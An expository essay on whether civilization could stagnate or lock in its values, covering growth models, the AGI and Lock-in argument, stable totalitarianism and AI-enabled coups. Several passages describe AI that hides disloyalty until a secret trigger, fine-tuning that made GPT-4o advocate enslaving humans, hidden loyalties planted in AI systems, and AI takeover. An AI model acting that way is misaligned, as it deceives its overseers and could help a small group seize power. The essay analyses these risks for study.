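Finally, humanity might decide to stop developing technology. Bostrom asks how enough people would come to want this, how the decision would bind every country and underground movement, and what would prevent its reversal. He also requires that the means of enforcing it not make the society posthuman, but this affects only how he classifies the outcome, since technological development would have stopped either way.

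Bostrom allows that institutions or attitudes could also block development without anyone intending it. Falling birth rates might do so.

### Fewer people, fewer ideas

In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), the economist Charles Jones starts from models in which people produce the new ideas that drive growth. Most such models assume a constant or growing population. But a population needs slightly more than two children per woman to maintain itself, and according to United Nations figures from 2019, the rate was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China and 1.3 in Italy and Spain.

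In a simplified version of his model, A is the stock of knowledge, N is the population, and

growth rate of A = αN/A^β.

Here α is a constant, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates. Income per person rises in proportion to A.

The evidence that β is above zero is strong. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that doubling the density of computer chips on the usual schedule takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and it finds the same pattern in other industries. In a passage that Warsh quotes in *The great productivity stagnation*, it estimates that research productivity across the United States as a whole halves every 13 years. Constant growth would then require research effort to double every 13 years and grow about a thousandfold in 130 years, which no human population could supply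 for long.

However, *Draft for comment*, an essay on this research, points out that stagnation does not follow just because ideas are getting harder to find. Suppose the population stays constant, income is initially growing at 1% a year, and β is 3, a value consistent with the evidence from Bloom and colleagues. Income doubles in about 230 years, and the next doubling takes about 1,900 years. Growth keeps slowing, but income has no upper limit.

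A shrinking population does impose a limit. If it falls at a rate η per year, income per person approaches

y* = y0(1 + βg/η)^(1/β),

where y0 is present income and g is its present growth rate. With g and η both at 1% and β at 3, income levels off at about 1.6 times its present level. Another set of estimates gives 1.9 times, and if ideas were not getting harder to find at all, the figure would be 2.7. The limit exists because a population shrinking by 1% a year has only a finite amount of research ahead of it. Everyone from now until the end would contribute only as many years of work as a population of today's size would in a century.

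Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet". Living standards stop rising while the population keeps falling, so it cannot last indefinitely. Eight billion people declining by 1% a year would number about 1,000 after 1,600 years and fewer than one after 2,300, so the decline must end in extinction or a reversal. A prosperous society may get little warning. In simulations of a simple foraging economy, *Low Total Fertility in Simple Economic Systems* (2024) links falling population to rising wealth, which could draw a society into a range where random fluctuations eventually wipe it out.

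Jones notes that groups with high fertility may come to dominate, which could reverse the population decline, but he leaves this possibility out of his model. He cites Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, where women have had more than seven children on average in recent decades. If 1% of humanity belonged to groups growing by 1% a year and the rest to groups shrinking by 1% a year, the total population would reach its lowest point after about 230 years, at a fifth of its original size, and then grow again. This recovery would require enough of the children in high-fertility groups to have large families themselves.

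Governments could also encourage larger families, but Jones finds that they might act too late. He considers a planner who chooses the birth rate that is best for a typical family and its descendants, counting the ideas that extra children would produce. If the planner takes over early, population and income grow indefinitely. But once productivity growth falls below about 0.1% a year, even the planner's best choice leads to an empty planet. By then, knowledge is so abundant relative to the population that one more child's ideas add too little to justify the time spent raising the child. With productivity growth starting at 2% and the population shrinking by 0.5% a year, the model reaches this point after about 260 years.

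This trap depends on people's preferences. If people cared more about having descendants than the model assumes, they could still raise the birth rate after the threshold, and growth would resume.

MacAskill relies on both trends in *What We Owe the Future*. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* summarizes him as arguing that innovation keeps getting harder and that fertility falls as countries grow richer. Like Trammell and Aschenbrenner, he worries that a civilization stalled at a dangerous level of technology might end in catastrophe.

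### Research by machines

For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* describes two forces that could offset the slowdown. One is research talent that has gone unused because of poverty in China and India and barriers to women. Using it could give growth a large boost, but only until everyone with the talent for research has the chance to do it. The other is AI that assists or replaces human researchers, and its supply could keep growing while the human population shrinks.

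In Jones's equation, this means replacing N with the research effort of machines. If that effort grows by 6% a year and β is 3, knowledge grows by 2% a year in the long run, however few people remain. Even a constant machine workforce would remove the upper limit on income, although growth would keep slowing. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) likewise finds, in a growth model, that productivity can grow faster than the population shrinks if research contributes strongly enough to growth.

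However, machines would have to do all of the research themselves. If every discovery still needed a person to run a trial or approve a result, the shrinking number of people would limit progress as before. The machines would also need to maintain and power themselves, or they would stop when their human technicians died out.

AI systems already do some research, but a growing number of discoveries is not enough to show that stagnation is over. In Jones's model, A represents productivity, so a thousand new theorems raise it only if they help someone produce more. Bloom and colleagues treat growth as the number of effective researchers multiplied by their productivity. If AI greatly increased the number of effective researchers and growth did not speed up, their productivity must have fallen, perhaps because testing and adoption could not keep pace. Such delays could keep productivity figures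 flat for years, but even a delay of two centuries would not make stagnation permanent.

Automated research is a more promising way out of accidental stagnation than out of deliberate stagnation, because a society that wants to stop advancing can switch the machines off.

### Stability by choice

A civilization confined to one planet has a good reason to stop increasing its energy use, because almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, including energy from nuclear power. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that if energy use grows by about 1% a year, an Earth-like planet becomes uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years. Human energy use now adds about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre, compared with about 240 from absorbed sunlight. At 1% annual growth, the two would be equal after about 870 years, and their simple formula then gives an average surface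 temperature of almost 70°C. Producing a tenth as much waste heat would delay this by about 230 years.

The growth would therefore have to slow, stop or move into space. But a society with a fixed energy supply could keep gaining knowledge and improving its medicine, materials and computers for a very long time.

*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) applies similar reasoning to other civilizations. The Fermi paradox is that nobody has seen signs of extraterrestrials, although a civilization could spread across the galaxy in 1 to 100 million years and the galaxy is about 10 billion years old. The paper suggests that exponential growth may be unsustainable, so that civilizations either collapse or grow more slowly. It cites peoples such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari, who are as intelligent as anyone else but have not expanded exponentially.

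A civilization can grow more slowly without stagnating. If it settled one new star system every thousand years, it would have reached only 10 million of the galaxy's hundred billion or more stars in 10 billion years, so it could easily have missed the Earth even though it never stopped expanding. Haqq-Misra and Baum accept that sustainable civilizations might still settle space. They also concede that the limits may apply only beyond a single planet, and that endless exponential growth may be possible even if nobody has achieved it.

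In *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, Wong and Bartlett (2022) think a civilization may have to give up growth as a goal. They start from research on cities, where measures such as wages, patents and crime rise roughly as population to the power 1.2, so a city twice as large has about 2.3 times as much of each. In the growth equation they adopt, this scaling drives population and resource demand towards infinity in a finite time. A major innovation can postpone the crisis, but the next crisis comes sooner. At an exponent of 1.2, a population 32 times as large has half as long between crises.

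Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet is turning the world into a single city of this kind. Eventually the crises would come faster than people could innovate, and civilization would collapse, an outcome they call "asymptotic burnout". The alternative is a "homeostatic awakening", in which people recognize the danger in time and put stability and well-being ahead of growth. Their smaller examples of this are the ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the moratorium on whaling, and the fall in the world's nuclear arsenal from over 70,000 warheads to under 14,000.

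Wong and Bartlett acknowledge that there is no direct evidence for their hypothesis, and that cities may be a poor guide to a connected planet. The magazine Reason calls it a "gussied-up Malthusian parable", after the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued that population tends to outgrow its food supply. Present birth rates support this criticism, since people in the richest and most connected countries have too few children to maintain their numbers. Energy demand could still grow uncontrollably if machines replaced people. The examples of awakening involve giving up a particular product or practice, not growth itself, and governments could reverse any of them. Wong and Bartlett explain why a civilization might choose equilibrium, but they don't explain why its descendants would maintain it.

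### What would stop someone from starting again?

Culture could discourage later generations from resuming development. In "Living with the Land", one of the thousand-year scenarios by Haqq-Misra and colleagues, rituals and oral traditions teach people to avoid technology. But traditions change, and even if a society destroyed its books and machines, its descendants would be in much the same position as the people who first invented them.

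A minority might also refuse to stop growing. In the scenario "Out of Eden", opponents of technology restore the Earth and limit their own growth, while its supporters expand into space. The Earth may stay as its inhabitants want it, but the civilization as a whole has not stagnated. Even a group with only 0.1% of the world's output would produce more than the rest of the world combined after about 700 years if it grew by 1% a year while everyone else's output stayed constant.

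The majority would have to stop every group that broke the ban before it became too strong. But enforcers who had given up research would be using the same tools for centuries against opponents who could invent new ones. If the enforcers kept inventing to stay ahead, their own technology would not have stagnated. A lasting ban therefore needs enforcement that can catch every challenger early without further improvement.

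## How AI could make institutions last

A human government that tried to enforce a rule forever would have to rely on officials who age, quarrel and hand over to successors. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would end this dependence on people. By AGI they mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, though it would not have to be superintelligent.

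They make three claims, all of which assume AGI. First, people could preserve a very detailed specification of values without losing any of it. Second, with enough investment, people could build AI-run institutions that would very probably pursue any of a wide variety of values competently until an outside force stopped them or the values themselves required them to stop. Third, if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could keep operating for at least millions of years and perhaps trillions.

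Finnveden and colleagues claim only that people could do this. They say little about whether anyone will, and they do not claim that it would be good. Fixing bad values in place could be an existential catastrophe, though some permanent protections, such as basic human rights, might be worth having. The philosopher William MacAskill argued in a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin that locking in even today's best guesses forever would risk building in errors that nobody can yet see.

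Finnveden and colleagues are fairly sure that an institution could store its values and fend off rivals. They are less sure that people can build AI systems that share the institution's aims and keep sharing them. They find stability for millions of years on Earth more plausible than stability for trillions, because a society could last millions of years without new technology but would need it to survive the death of the Sun. Leaving aside alien civilizations, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they consider 20% a fairly safe minimum. These probabilities reflect uncertainty about whether such stability is possible at all and are not hazard rates.

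### Copying values without errors

A text preserves only a little of what its writer thought. Nobody can now ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they never imagined. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be an emulation of a human brain, or an AI that had spent a long time learning what an institution's founders meant, including how they would have handled hard cases.

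All stored data decays, and the basic remedy is to keep several copies and compare them regularly. To use invented numbers, suppose a specification is a billion bits long, and each bit in each copy has a one in a million chance of flipping in any year. Once a year, a repair program compares the copies and resets any bit that differs from the majority. An error then lasts only if the same bit flips in most of the copies in the same year. With three copies, it has to flip in two, and the chance of this for any one bit is about 3 × (10^−6)^2, or three in a trillion. Across a billion bits, that comes to about 0.003 lasting errors a year.

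| Copies | Average wait for a lasting error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 hours |
| 3 | 330 years |
| 5 | 100 million years |
| 7 | 29 trillion years |

Seven copies have about a 97% chance of getting through a trillion years without a single lasting error, provided they are regularly compared and repaired. If nobody compared the copies for a million years, a majority vote at the end would get about 35% of the bits wrong, compared with 50% for random guessing.

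The calculation also assumes that the copies fail independently. Suppose that something, such as a fault in the repair program, damages most copies in the same way once every million years on average. The average wait for a lasting error then falls from 29 trillion years to about a million, and adding copies doesn't lengthen it. The chance of going ten million years without a lasting error is about 0.005%.

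Finnveden and colleagues think errors can fairly be treated as independent when they come from small hardware faults but not when they come from large events, since a meteor that hits a computer damages every bit in it at once. They would therefore spread the copies across the Earth and eventually across space, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. Spreading the copies out would not protect them from a design flaw they all share.

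A mind has to run as well as be stored, so its computation needs protection from errors too. The simplest method is to break a calculation into steps, perform each step on several machines, and pass on the most common result. The number of machines needed for each step grows with the logarithm of the number of operations, so squaring the length of a calculation only doubles it. This part of the argument is sound, but the method guarantees only that a program runs as written, and a program that learns can do that and still end up with different aims.

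### Can a mind learn and keep its aims?

Value drift is gradual change in what a person, society or machine aims at. If an AI kept its aims in a separate file, it could learn anything without altering them, and an institution would only have to protect the file. Human values don't seem to work like this. They are spread across habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, all of which experience can change. Finnveden and colleagues accept that AGI may be similar. They also raise the subtler problem that aims depend on concepts, and an AI's concepts may shift as it learns more about the world.

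Experiments on present systems make this worry concrete. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model sometimes answered questions unrelated to code with dangerous advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the examples included an innocent reason for wanting flawed code, such as a class on computer security. The change was noticeable because the answers were so lurid, and a milder one would have been harder to detect.

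An institution would have several defences. It could often reset its AI systems to a state it had already tested. For an important decision, it could start fresh copies of the original mind, brief each one differently, and compare their verdicts. If a researcher had to think about a topic for years, copies who had thought about it much less could supervise the work and approve or reject each new idea. If an argument changed the aims of every mind that encountered it, the institution could build simple AI systems to recognize the argument and keep everyone away from it.

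Majority voting among copies of a mind corrects only random drift. If seven copies read the same argument and it changes all of them, they will vote unanimously for the new values, and the error correction will then preserve those values. Finnveden and colleagues therefore also rely on supervisors who have not read the argument. But these supervisors can tell only that a better-informed copy now disagrees with them, not whether the argument corrupted the copy or helped it understand something.

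The need for interpretation makes this worse. Suppose the founders order an institution to preserve democracy, and a million years later most of the voters are digital minds that can copy themselves overnight. Does every copy get a vote? A judge newly restored from storage would have to learn a great deal about the new world to answer, and may then no longer judge as the founders would have. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a cautious institution could choose an option that is clearly not disastrous, even if it is not the best. It could also stop philosophical inquiry, or halt technological progress so that new dilemmas never arise.

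Their case is therefore strongest for an institution willing to stagnate. An institution that kept thinking would be more likely to drift. It might also end up with similar values wherever it started, for example if there are moral truths that any careful inquirer would find. Finnveden and colleagues concede that if values do converge in this way, their claim that people could fix a wide variety of values in place is false for institutions that pursue philosophy seriously.

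All of this assumes that the AI systems share the institution's aims. Ensuring that they do is the alignment problem, but the institution would need to solve only an easy version of it. Its systems would not need to be smarter than people, and their values would only need to be approximately right. They could also be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could forbid faster rivals. The institution could test each system in thousands of simulated situations before trusting it.

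Some situations are impossible to simulate, though. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product can be beyond any available computer. A disloyal system could behave loyally until someone gave it the factors of a particular number, which its testers would be unable to compute. Finnveden and colleagues would closely supervise a system whenever it received such an input, and would examine its internal computations for signs of disloyalty. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to commit large resources could make its systems transparent enough.

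Others are much less hopeful. Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) paraphrases Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as arguing that knowing how evolution or training shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want in other circumstances. An institution that lasted a million years would meet many such circumstances. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if people deploy AGI widely without solving alignment, AI systems with other aims will probably end up in charge, so failing to solve alignment would not bring back ordinary human politics.

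### What ended earlier regimes

No government has lasted anywhere near a million years, so the obvious objection to *AGI and Lock-in* is that none ever will. Finnveden and colleagues respond by examining whether each cause of past failures would still operate.

Foreign intervention has ended many regimes. The Allies defeated Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, and the Spanish and their native allies conquered the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also change a society without invading. Japan had almost given up firearms, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in other countries were plainly richer and happier. A world government would face no outside influence, at least on Earth. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such a government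 would be feasible if enough of the world wanted it.

Aging and death force every ruler to hand over power. Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Yet an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without aging, the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer. AI systems would not age, and an assassin could not kill one that had copies in many places.

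Technological and social change can favour new values. Farming brought people together in large settlements, which suited hierarchies better than equality, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end if people ever invented everything worth inventing. Finnveden and colleagues think it would stop threatening institutions sooner, because no invention would help a powerless faction enough to defeat an institution with unlimited loyal workers. That seems right for most inventions. The dangerous exception would be a weapon or a form of AI that the institution had refused to develop, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that an institution might have to watch for and suppress such technologies.

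Internal rebellions succeed when a regime's own supporters join in or stand aside, or when the rebels are strong enough to win anyway. Using AI systems with the right aims as soldiers and officials would rule out the first kind of rebellion, and a large enough advantage in power would rule out the second. The institution could even assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain or more cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost some $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. But the price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and ten years at those rates would reduce the annual cost to roughly $2 trillion to $120 trillion.

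Finnveden and colleagues doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. An institution might only need to control very destructive weapons and unauthorized space travel, and perhaps the spread of a few ideas. Even if nobody could overthrow it, it might still let people change its policies by voting.

These four safeguards overlap, since nearly all of them depend on the institution's dominance, the loyalty of its AI systems, or both. A single failure could therefore reopen several exits at once. The main uncertainty that Finnveden and colleagues admit to here involves such a failure. They say that in a highly centralized world, one computer attack might cause worldwide damage that a more divided world would have contained.

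### Karnofsky's doubts and Hanson's objections

Holden Karnofsky had already argued more briefly for lock-in in a series claiming that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he called the argument one of the weakest parts of the series and his earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". His list of things that keep societies changing overlaps with the one in *AGI and Lock-in*, but he adds governments' limited ability to see and control what goes on, and most modern governments' desire to improve things. Advanced technology could weaken both, the second by leaving less to improve. His most extreme example is a simulated world of digital people, programmed to reset itself whenever any key feature changes.

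Competition between societies is the exception on Karnofsky's list. Better technology helps attackers as well as defenders, so a government with perfect control at home could still lose a war. Karnofsky reports that Hanson pressed this point against him, and replies that competition might end in any of three ways: the first society to develop advanced AI might gain an unbeatable lead, the major powers might agree to divide up the galaxy, or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives a very similar list of what could stop competitive pressure: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. He finds it hard to see what else could.

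If competition continued, Karnofsky thinks its results might be predictable, because the most ambitious and hardest-working digital beings would fill the galaxy. The alternative to both outcomes is a future that stays open, perhaps because people deliberately keep it that way. He is far from confident in any of this, and says that most of the important points in his series would hold even without lock-in.

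Karnofsky also argues that lock-in becomes more likely over time. A society that rejects it this century may choose it in the next, whereas a few years under a government that wants it could make it permanent. Finnveden and colleagues make a similar point. In a Markov chain, this reasoning holds if the chance of entering a locked-in state does not shrink too quickly and the state has no exit. But the two sides disagree about whether it has an exit. If locked-in societies sometimes fail, a long future also gives them many chances to do so.

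Hanson's own objections appear in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 review of *What We Owe the Future*. The book suggests that whoever controls AI systems could keep their own values in force forever, because the systems need never die. Hanson answers that living forever does not keep values fixed. Cities, firms and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. (A commenter objected that firms do decay with age.) Hanson adds that software can also last forever, but it "consistently rots". He also doubts that AGI will keep its values in a separate module that learning does not change.

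He does not think immortality would produce a takeover either, since many immortal powers could go on competing. The only scenario he considers remotely adequate is a single AI rapidly becoming far more capable than all of humanity, and he has long been sceptical of it. Even a power that did take over the Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

*AGI and Lock-in* answers some of these objections. It does not infer stable values from immortality, and it includes resets and supervisors because values may not be separable. Finnveden and colleagues accept the objection about aliens, which would still leave an institution a billion years. They have less of an answer to the objection about takeover, since they assume a dominant institution and ask only whether it could last.

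Hanson's most instructive objection is his remark about software. An old program usually stops working, even though its code is unchanged, because the machines and formats around it have changed. An institution with perfectly preserved values could fail in the same way if it followed its original instructions in a world they no longer fit. It could avoid this by updating the instructions, which risks drift, or by preventing the world from changing.

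Hanson also warns that efforts to prevent value lock-in could cause it. In his book, MacAskill recommends limits on competition between cultures and a long period of reflection before humanity does anything irreversible. He acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to impose such a pause could also make its own values permanent. He expects values to converge much faster under such regulation than under free competition.

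### Does everything else wash out?

MacAskill returned to the subject in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, where he answers the objection that only extinction has lasting effects. He accepts that history has been turbulent, but compares it to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins and then stops with the ball in one slot. So far, people have been unable to choose the next generation's values or build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes after they die. He thinks these causes of turbulence may disappear.

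He adds several mechanisms to those in *AGI and Lock-in*. The people in power when aging ends might still be in power a million years later. Parents and companies may be able to choose the preferences of the new beings they create, which could entrench the moral views of the time even without a dictator. People may also learn to modify their own minds. A religious zealot could make their faith immune to evidence, and someone who chose to obey a teacher could choose never to want to stop. If defenders had a lasting advantage over attackers, perhaps between star systems, the first division of territory would persist.

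None of these has to be complete at the outset. MacAskill imagines a world government that can very probably hold power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and then uses those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". To have any chance of lasting forever, the government would also have to reduce its risk of losing power from term to term, fast enough that the risks over all terms add up to a finite total. If the risk stayed at 10% per term, the government would have about a 35% chance of completing ten terms, which would take some 10,000 years, and a 12% chance of completing twenty, which would take some 10 million.

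MacAskill also denies that extinction is a special case. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilization. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe. If both chances are treated as even, there is about a 25% chance that it stays empty. Preventing extinction would then be worth about 75% less than if nothing could replace humanity, assuming the replacements would be as good. The hard-steps argument gives reason to doubt his odds for another species on Earth.

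His point about AI takeover doesn't depend on those odds. AI systems that displaced humanity would probably build their own civilization. Anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad for the long run is therefore comparing two futures that both contain a civilization, and cannot also hold that such comparisons are hopeless.

MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in how good the long-run future is, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI takeover. This is a personal judgement, not derived from a model. It also concerns something weaker than an absorbing state. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world, he thinks the outcome could affect how good the distant future is even if the victor's system of government later changed beyond recognition.

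## Stable totalitarianism

Most dictators want obedience, but totalitarian ones also want to change what people are like. "The totalitarian threat", Bryan Caplan's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), derives the usual marks of totalitarianism from that aim: an official ideology covering all of life, a single party under one leader, police terror, a centrally run economy, and party control of the armed forces and the media. Few people want to change so radically, so the regime has to threaten them, and to be believed it has to carry out many of its threats. Caplan attributes more than 100 million civilian deaths in the twentieth century to such governments.

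An ordinary autocracy does not try to control all of society, so it needs less terror. A regime can change from one type to the other without falling. According to Caplan, China was totalitarian under Mao Zedong and became merely authoritarian under Deng Xiaoping, although the same party stayed in power.

A world government is defined by its reach and could be democratic. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* warns that it could still degenerate into totalitarianism, and that people harmed by its policies would have no other country to move to. Stable totalitarianism combines the aim of total control with worldwide reach and a very long life. No regime has yet achieved worldwide reach or lasted that long.

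### Caplan's argument

The main totalitarian regimes were short-lived, and Caplan asks whether they had to be. The Nazis faced no serious opposition at home and lost power only through military defeat. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Caplan argues that their systems ended because the leadership changed, rather than because the systems did not work, as is commonly thought. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng in effect privatized farming, and Mikhail Gorbachev's moderate reforms grew until the Soviet Union broke up.

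Caplan attributes the new leaders' loss of faith largely to contact with freer, richer countries. A regime can shut out the rest of the world, as North Korea has done, but it then stops learning from other countries and eventually falls so far behind that they could remove it at little risk to themselves. A world regime would face neither problem, because its officials would have no better society to compare it with and no other country could overtake it if it stagnated. A world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's novel *1984*, would be nearly as stable, but one of them might split and a breakaway state might liberalize.

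Caplan expects better surveillance to add little by itself, because the police could already control the public by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The real danger to the regime came from secret sceptics inside the party. Brain scans that exposed disloyalty or genetic selection for obedience would therefore do more to prolong a regime. Longer lives for its leaders would also do more. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine could have kept them in peak condition.

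He estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. The estimate changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening under extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries does not fall in the next thousand years | 0.1% |
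| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan admits these figures are guesses, but they fit badly with the rest of his chapter. If unification would bring a 25% risk and the total risk is only 5%, the chance of unification can be at most 20%. Yet he writes that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. Someone who gave unification a 60% chance and accepted his 25% would have to put the total at 15% or more. His figures and his prediction are compatible if a world government could leave many countries nominally independent. The estimate also doesn't measure the risk of permanent totalitarianism, since it would count a regime that fell after 1,001 years.

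Caplan repeated the figure on Econlib (2008) and warned that turning to world government to prevent other global catastrophes could help bring about stable totalitarianism. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect against a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that a world democracy would have at least a modest chance of becoming totalitarian, and that no free country would then be left outside it.

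### How long autocracies last

There have been too few totalitarian regimes to study statistically, but there have been enough autocracies. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) records when 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 began and ended. It defines a regime by the rules, often unwritten, that determine which group its leaders come from. By this definition, Iran has had two regimes since 1925, a monarchy and the clerical state that replaced it in 1979, with no democratic period between them.

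On average, dictators hold power for about seven years before someone ousts them. The median autocratic regime lasts 14 years, and the median unbroken period of autocracy lasts 28 years by one common measure. About half of regimes survive the fall of their dictator, and fewer than a quarter of leadership changes lead to democracy.

The annual failure rate also depends on the type of regime. It is about 13% for military regimes and 2% for monarchies. At a constant 2%, a regime has about a 13% chance of lasting a century and a one-in-600-million chance of lasting a thousand years. An even chance of lasting a thousand years would require a failure rate nearly thirty times lower.

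Long-serving rulers are the closest match for the leader of a stable tyranny. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) examined rulers who had held power for at least 20 years, using data on 123 regimes between 1992 and 2019, excluding monarchies. Death in office was the most common exit (31%), followed by protests (24%). Coups accounted for 10%. A year after the ruler's exit, the same regime was still in place in 45% of cases, a new autocracy had replaced it in 31%, and the country was democratic in 24%. When the ruler was at least 65 and had concentrated power in his own hands, democracy followed in only 8% of cases.

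A dictator's natural death is especially unlikely to bring down the regime. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) reports a study by Frantz and Kendall-Taylor of all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87% of cases, the regime survived through the following year. According to Good Authority, coups took place in 6% of the years in which a dictator died in office, compared with 32% of the years in which a dictator left office in some other way.

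These findings are compatible with Caplan's emphasis on succession, because he is explaining why regimes moderate, and succession often moderates a regime without ending it. The Soviet and Chinese Communist parties kept power after Stalin and Mao died, so both regimes survived by the usual definition, but the mass killing did not continue on the old scale. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz similarly find that repression tends to ease in the five years after a dictator leaves, especially when he had ruled for 20 years or more.

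Even so, small risks accumulate. If a regime changed rulers every 20 years and had an 87% chance of surviving each change, it would have about a 0.1% chance of lasting a thousand years, assuming it faced no danger in between.

A world regime with ageless rulers would have neither neighbours nor natural successions, and no regime in these samples lacked both. Protests and coups could still occur, since they require neither. Foreign occupation has rarely removed long-serving rulers since the Cold War, which suggests that an end to invasions would not by itself make regimes last much longer. But neighbours also shelter exiles, arm rebels and show people another way to live. Every regime in the samples had neighbours, so the data cannot show how many coups and protests would have failed without them.

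The records are also too short to distinguish a long-lived tyranny from a permanent one. The data from Geddes and colleagues cover 4,587 country-years. Even if no regime had failed in that time, a statistician could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 1,500 a year, which is consistent with an average lifetime of 1,500 years.

### Ruling without human help

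All the rulers in these studies depended on people who could refuse to help them. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain that when huge crowds protest, the security forces usually decide the outcome, by declining to protect the ruler or by removing him. In Uzbekistan, the security forces obeyed Islam Karimov's orders to violently suppress the Andijan protests of 2005, and he stayed in office until he died.

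Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could end this dependence. Robots could replace soldiers, and software could replace officials and workers, which would make strikes and mass resignations useless. A ruler could also replace the supporters who helped him take power. Some of this already applies to weaker systems, but their main concern is AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking.

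They describe three ways a small group might use such systems to take over a country. A head of state could openly insist that military AI put his orders above the law. Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a hidden loyalty, which those systems would pass on to the successors they helped build. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to outplan or overpower everyone else. These routes can combine, since exclusive access would make it easier to hide a loyalty from inspectors.

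A group that seized one country in a coup would still have to gain control of the others to form a world regime. Bostrom suggested in a 2006 article that a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might subjugate the rest. Caplan answers that modern communications would make it very hard for the country to keep the breakthrough to itself for long enough. Davidson and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. Once AI can do AI research better than people, the leading project might improve its systems much faster than its rivals could, even if they knew what it was doing. The argument requires a large lead, and two projects a few months apart might deter each other.

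The best evidence on AI and autocratic control comes from facial recognition in China. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, found that local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The firms that won the contracts also went on to develop more new products, including commercial ones. So repression can fund innovation instead of stifling it, at least in a country that trades with the rest of the world. But facial recognition only helps the police, so the study cannot show what would happen if the police became unnecessary.

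One objection to the coup scenario is that nearly everyone would lose from a coup, including most officials, officers and rival companies, so they have strong reason to prevent it. But they might not act in time if AI advanced very quickly. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* adds that powerful people might remove safeguards that got in their way, and concludes that nobody yet knows how easy the problem is to solve.

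Developers could also train AI to refuse to join a coup. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* suggests that companies never need to produce a version that follows every instruction. Another objects that an AI which enforced its own values against people's wishes might be impossible to correct if those values were bad. A system that refuses illegal orders but lets people retrain it through a lawful process would largely avoid both problems, provided that no single person controlled the process.

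### What could still end the regime

Conflict within the elite usually changes the ruler but leaves the form of rule in place. In January 2022, during mass protests in Kazakhstan, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev forced his patron Nursultan Nazarbayev out of his last powerful post, and the rest of the elite quickly declared their loyalty to Tokayev. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz expect the regime to survive in most cases where insiders push a leader out. Elite splits are more dangerous to a regime when they encourage protesters and make soldiers hesitate, and an automated army would remove most of that danger. Rivals could still fight over who commands the machines, but they would have little chance of success if the machines obeyed only one person.

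However, a regime that depends on one person can end if that person changes their mind. Gorbachev needed his party's cooperation, but a ruler with perfectly obedient machines could order free elections and no hard-liner could stop him. If he had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so each year, the chance that he had not yet done so would be 37% after 10,000 years and about 0.005% after 100,000. He might also abandon the ideology but keep power, as ruling parties have often done.

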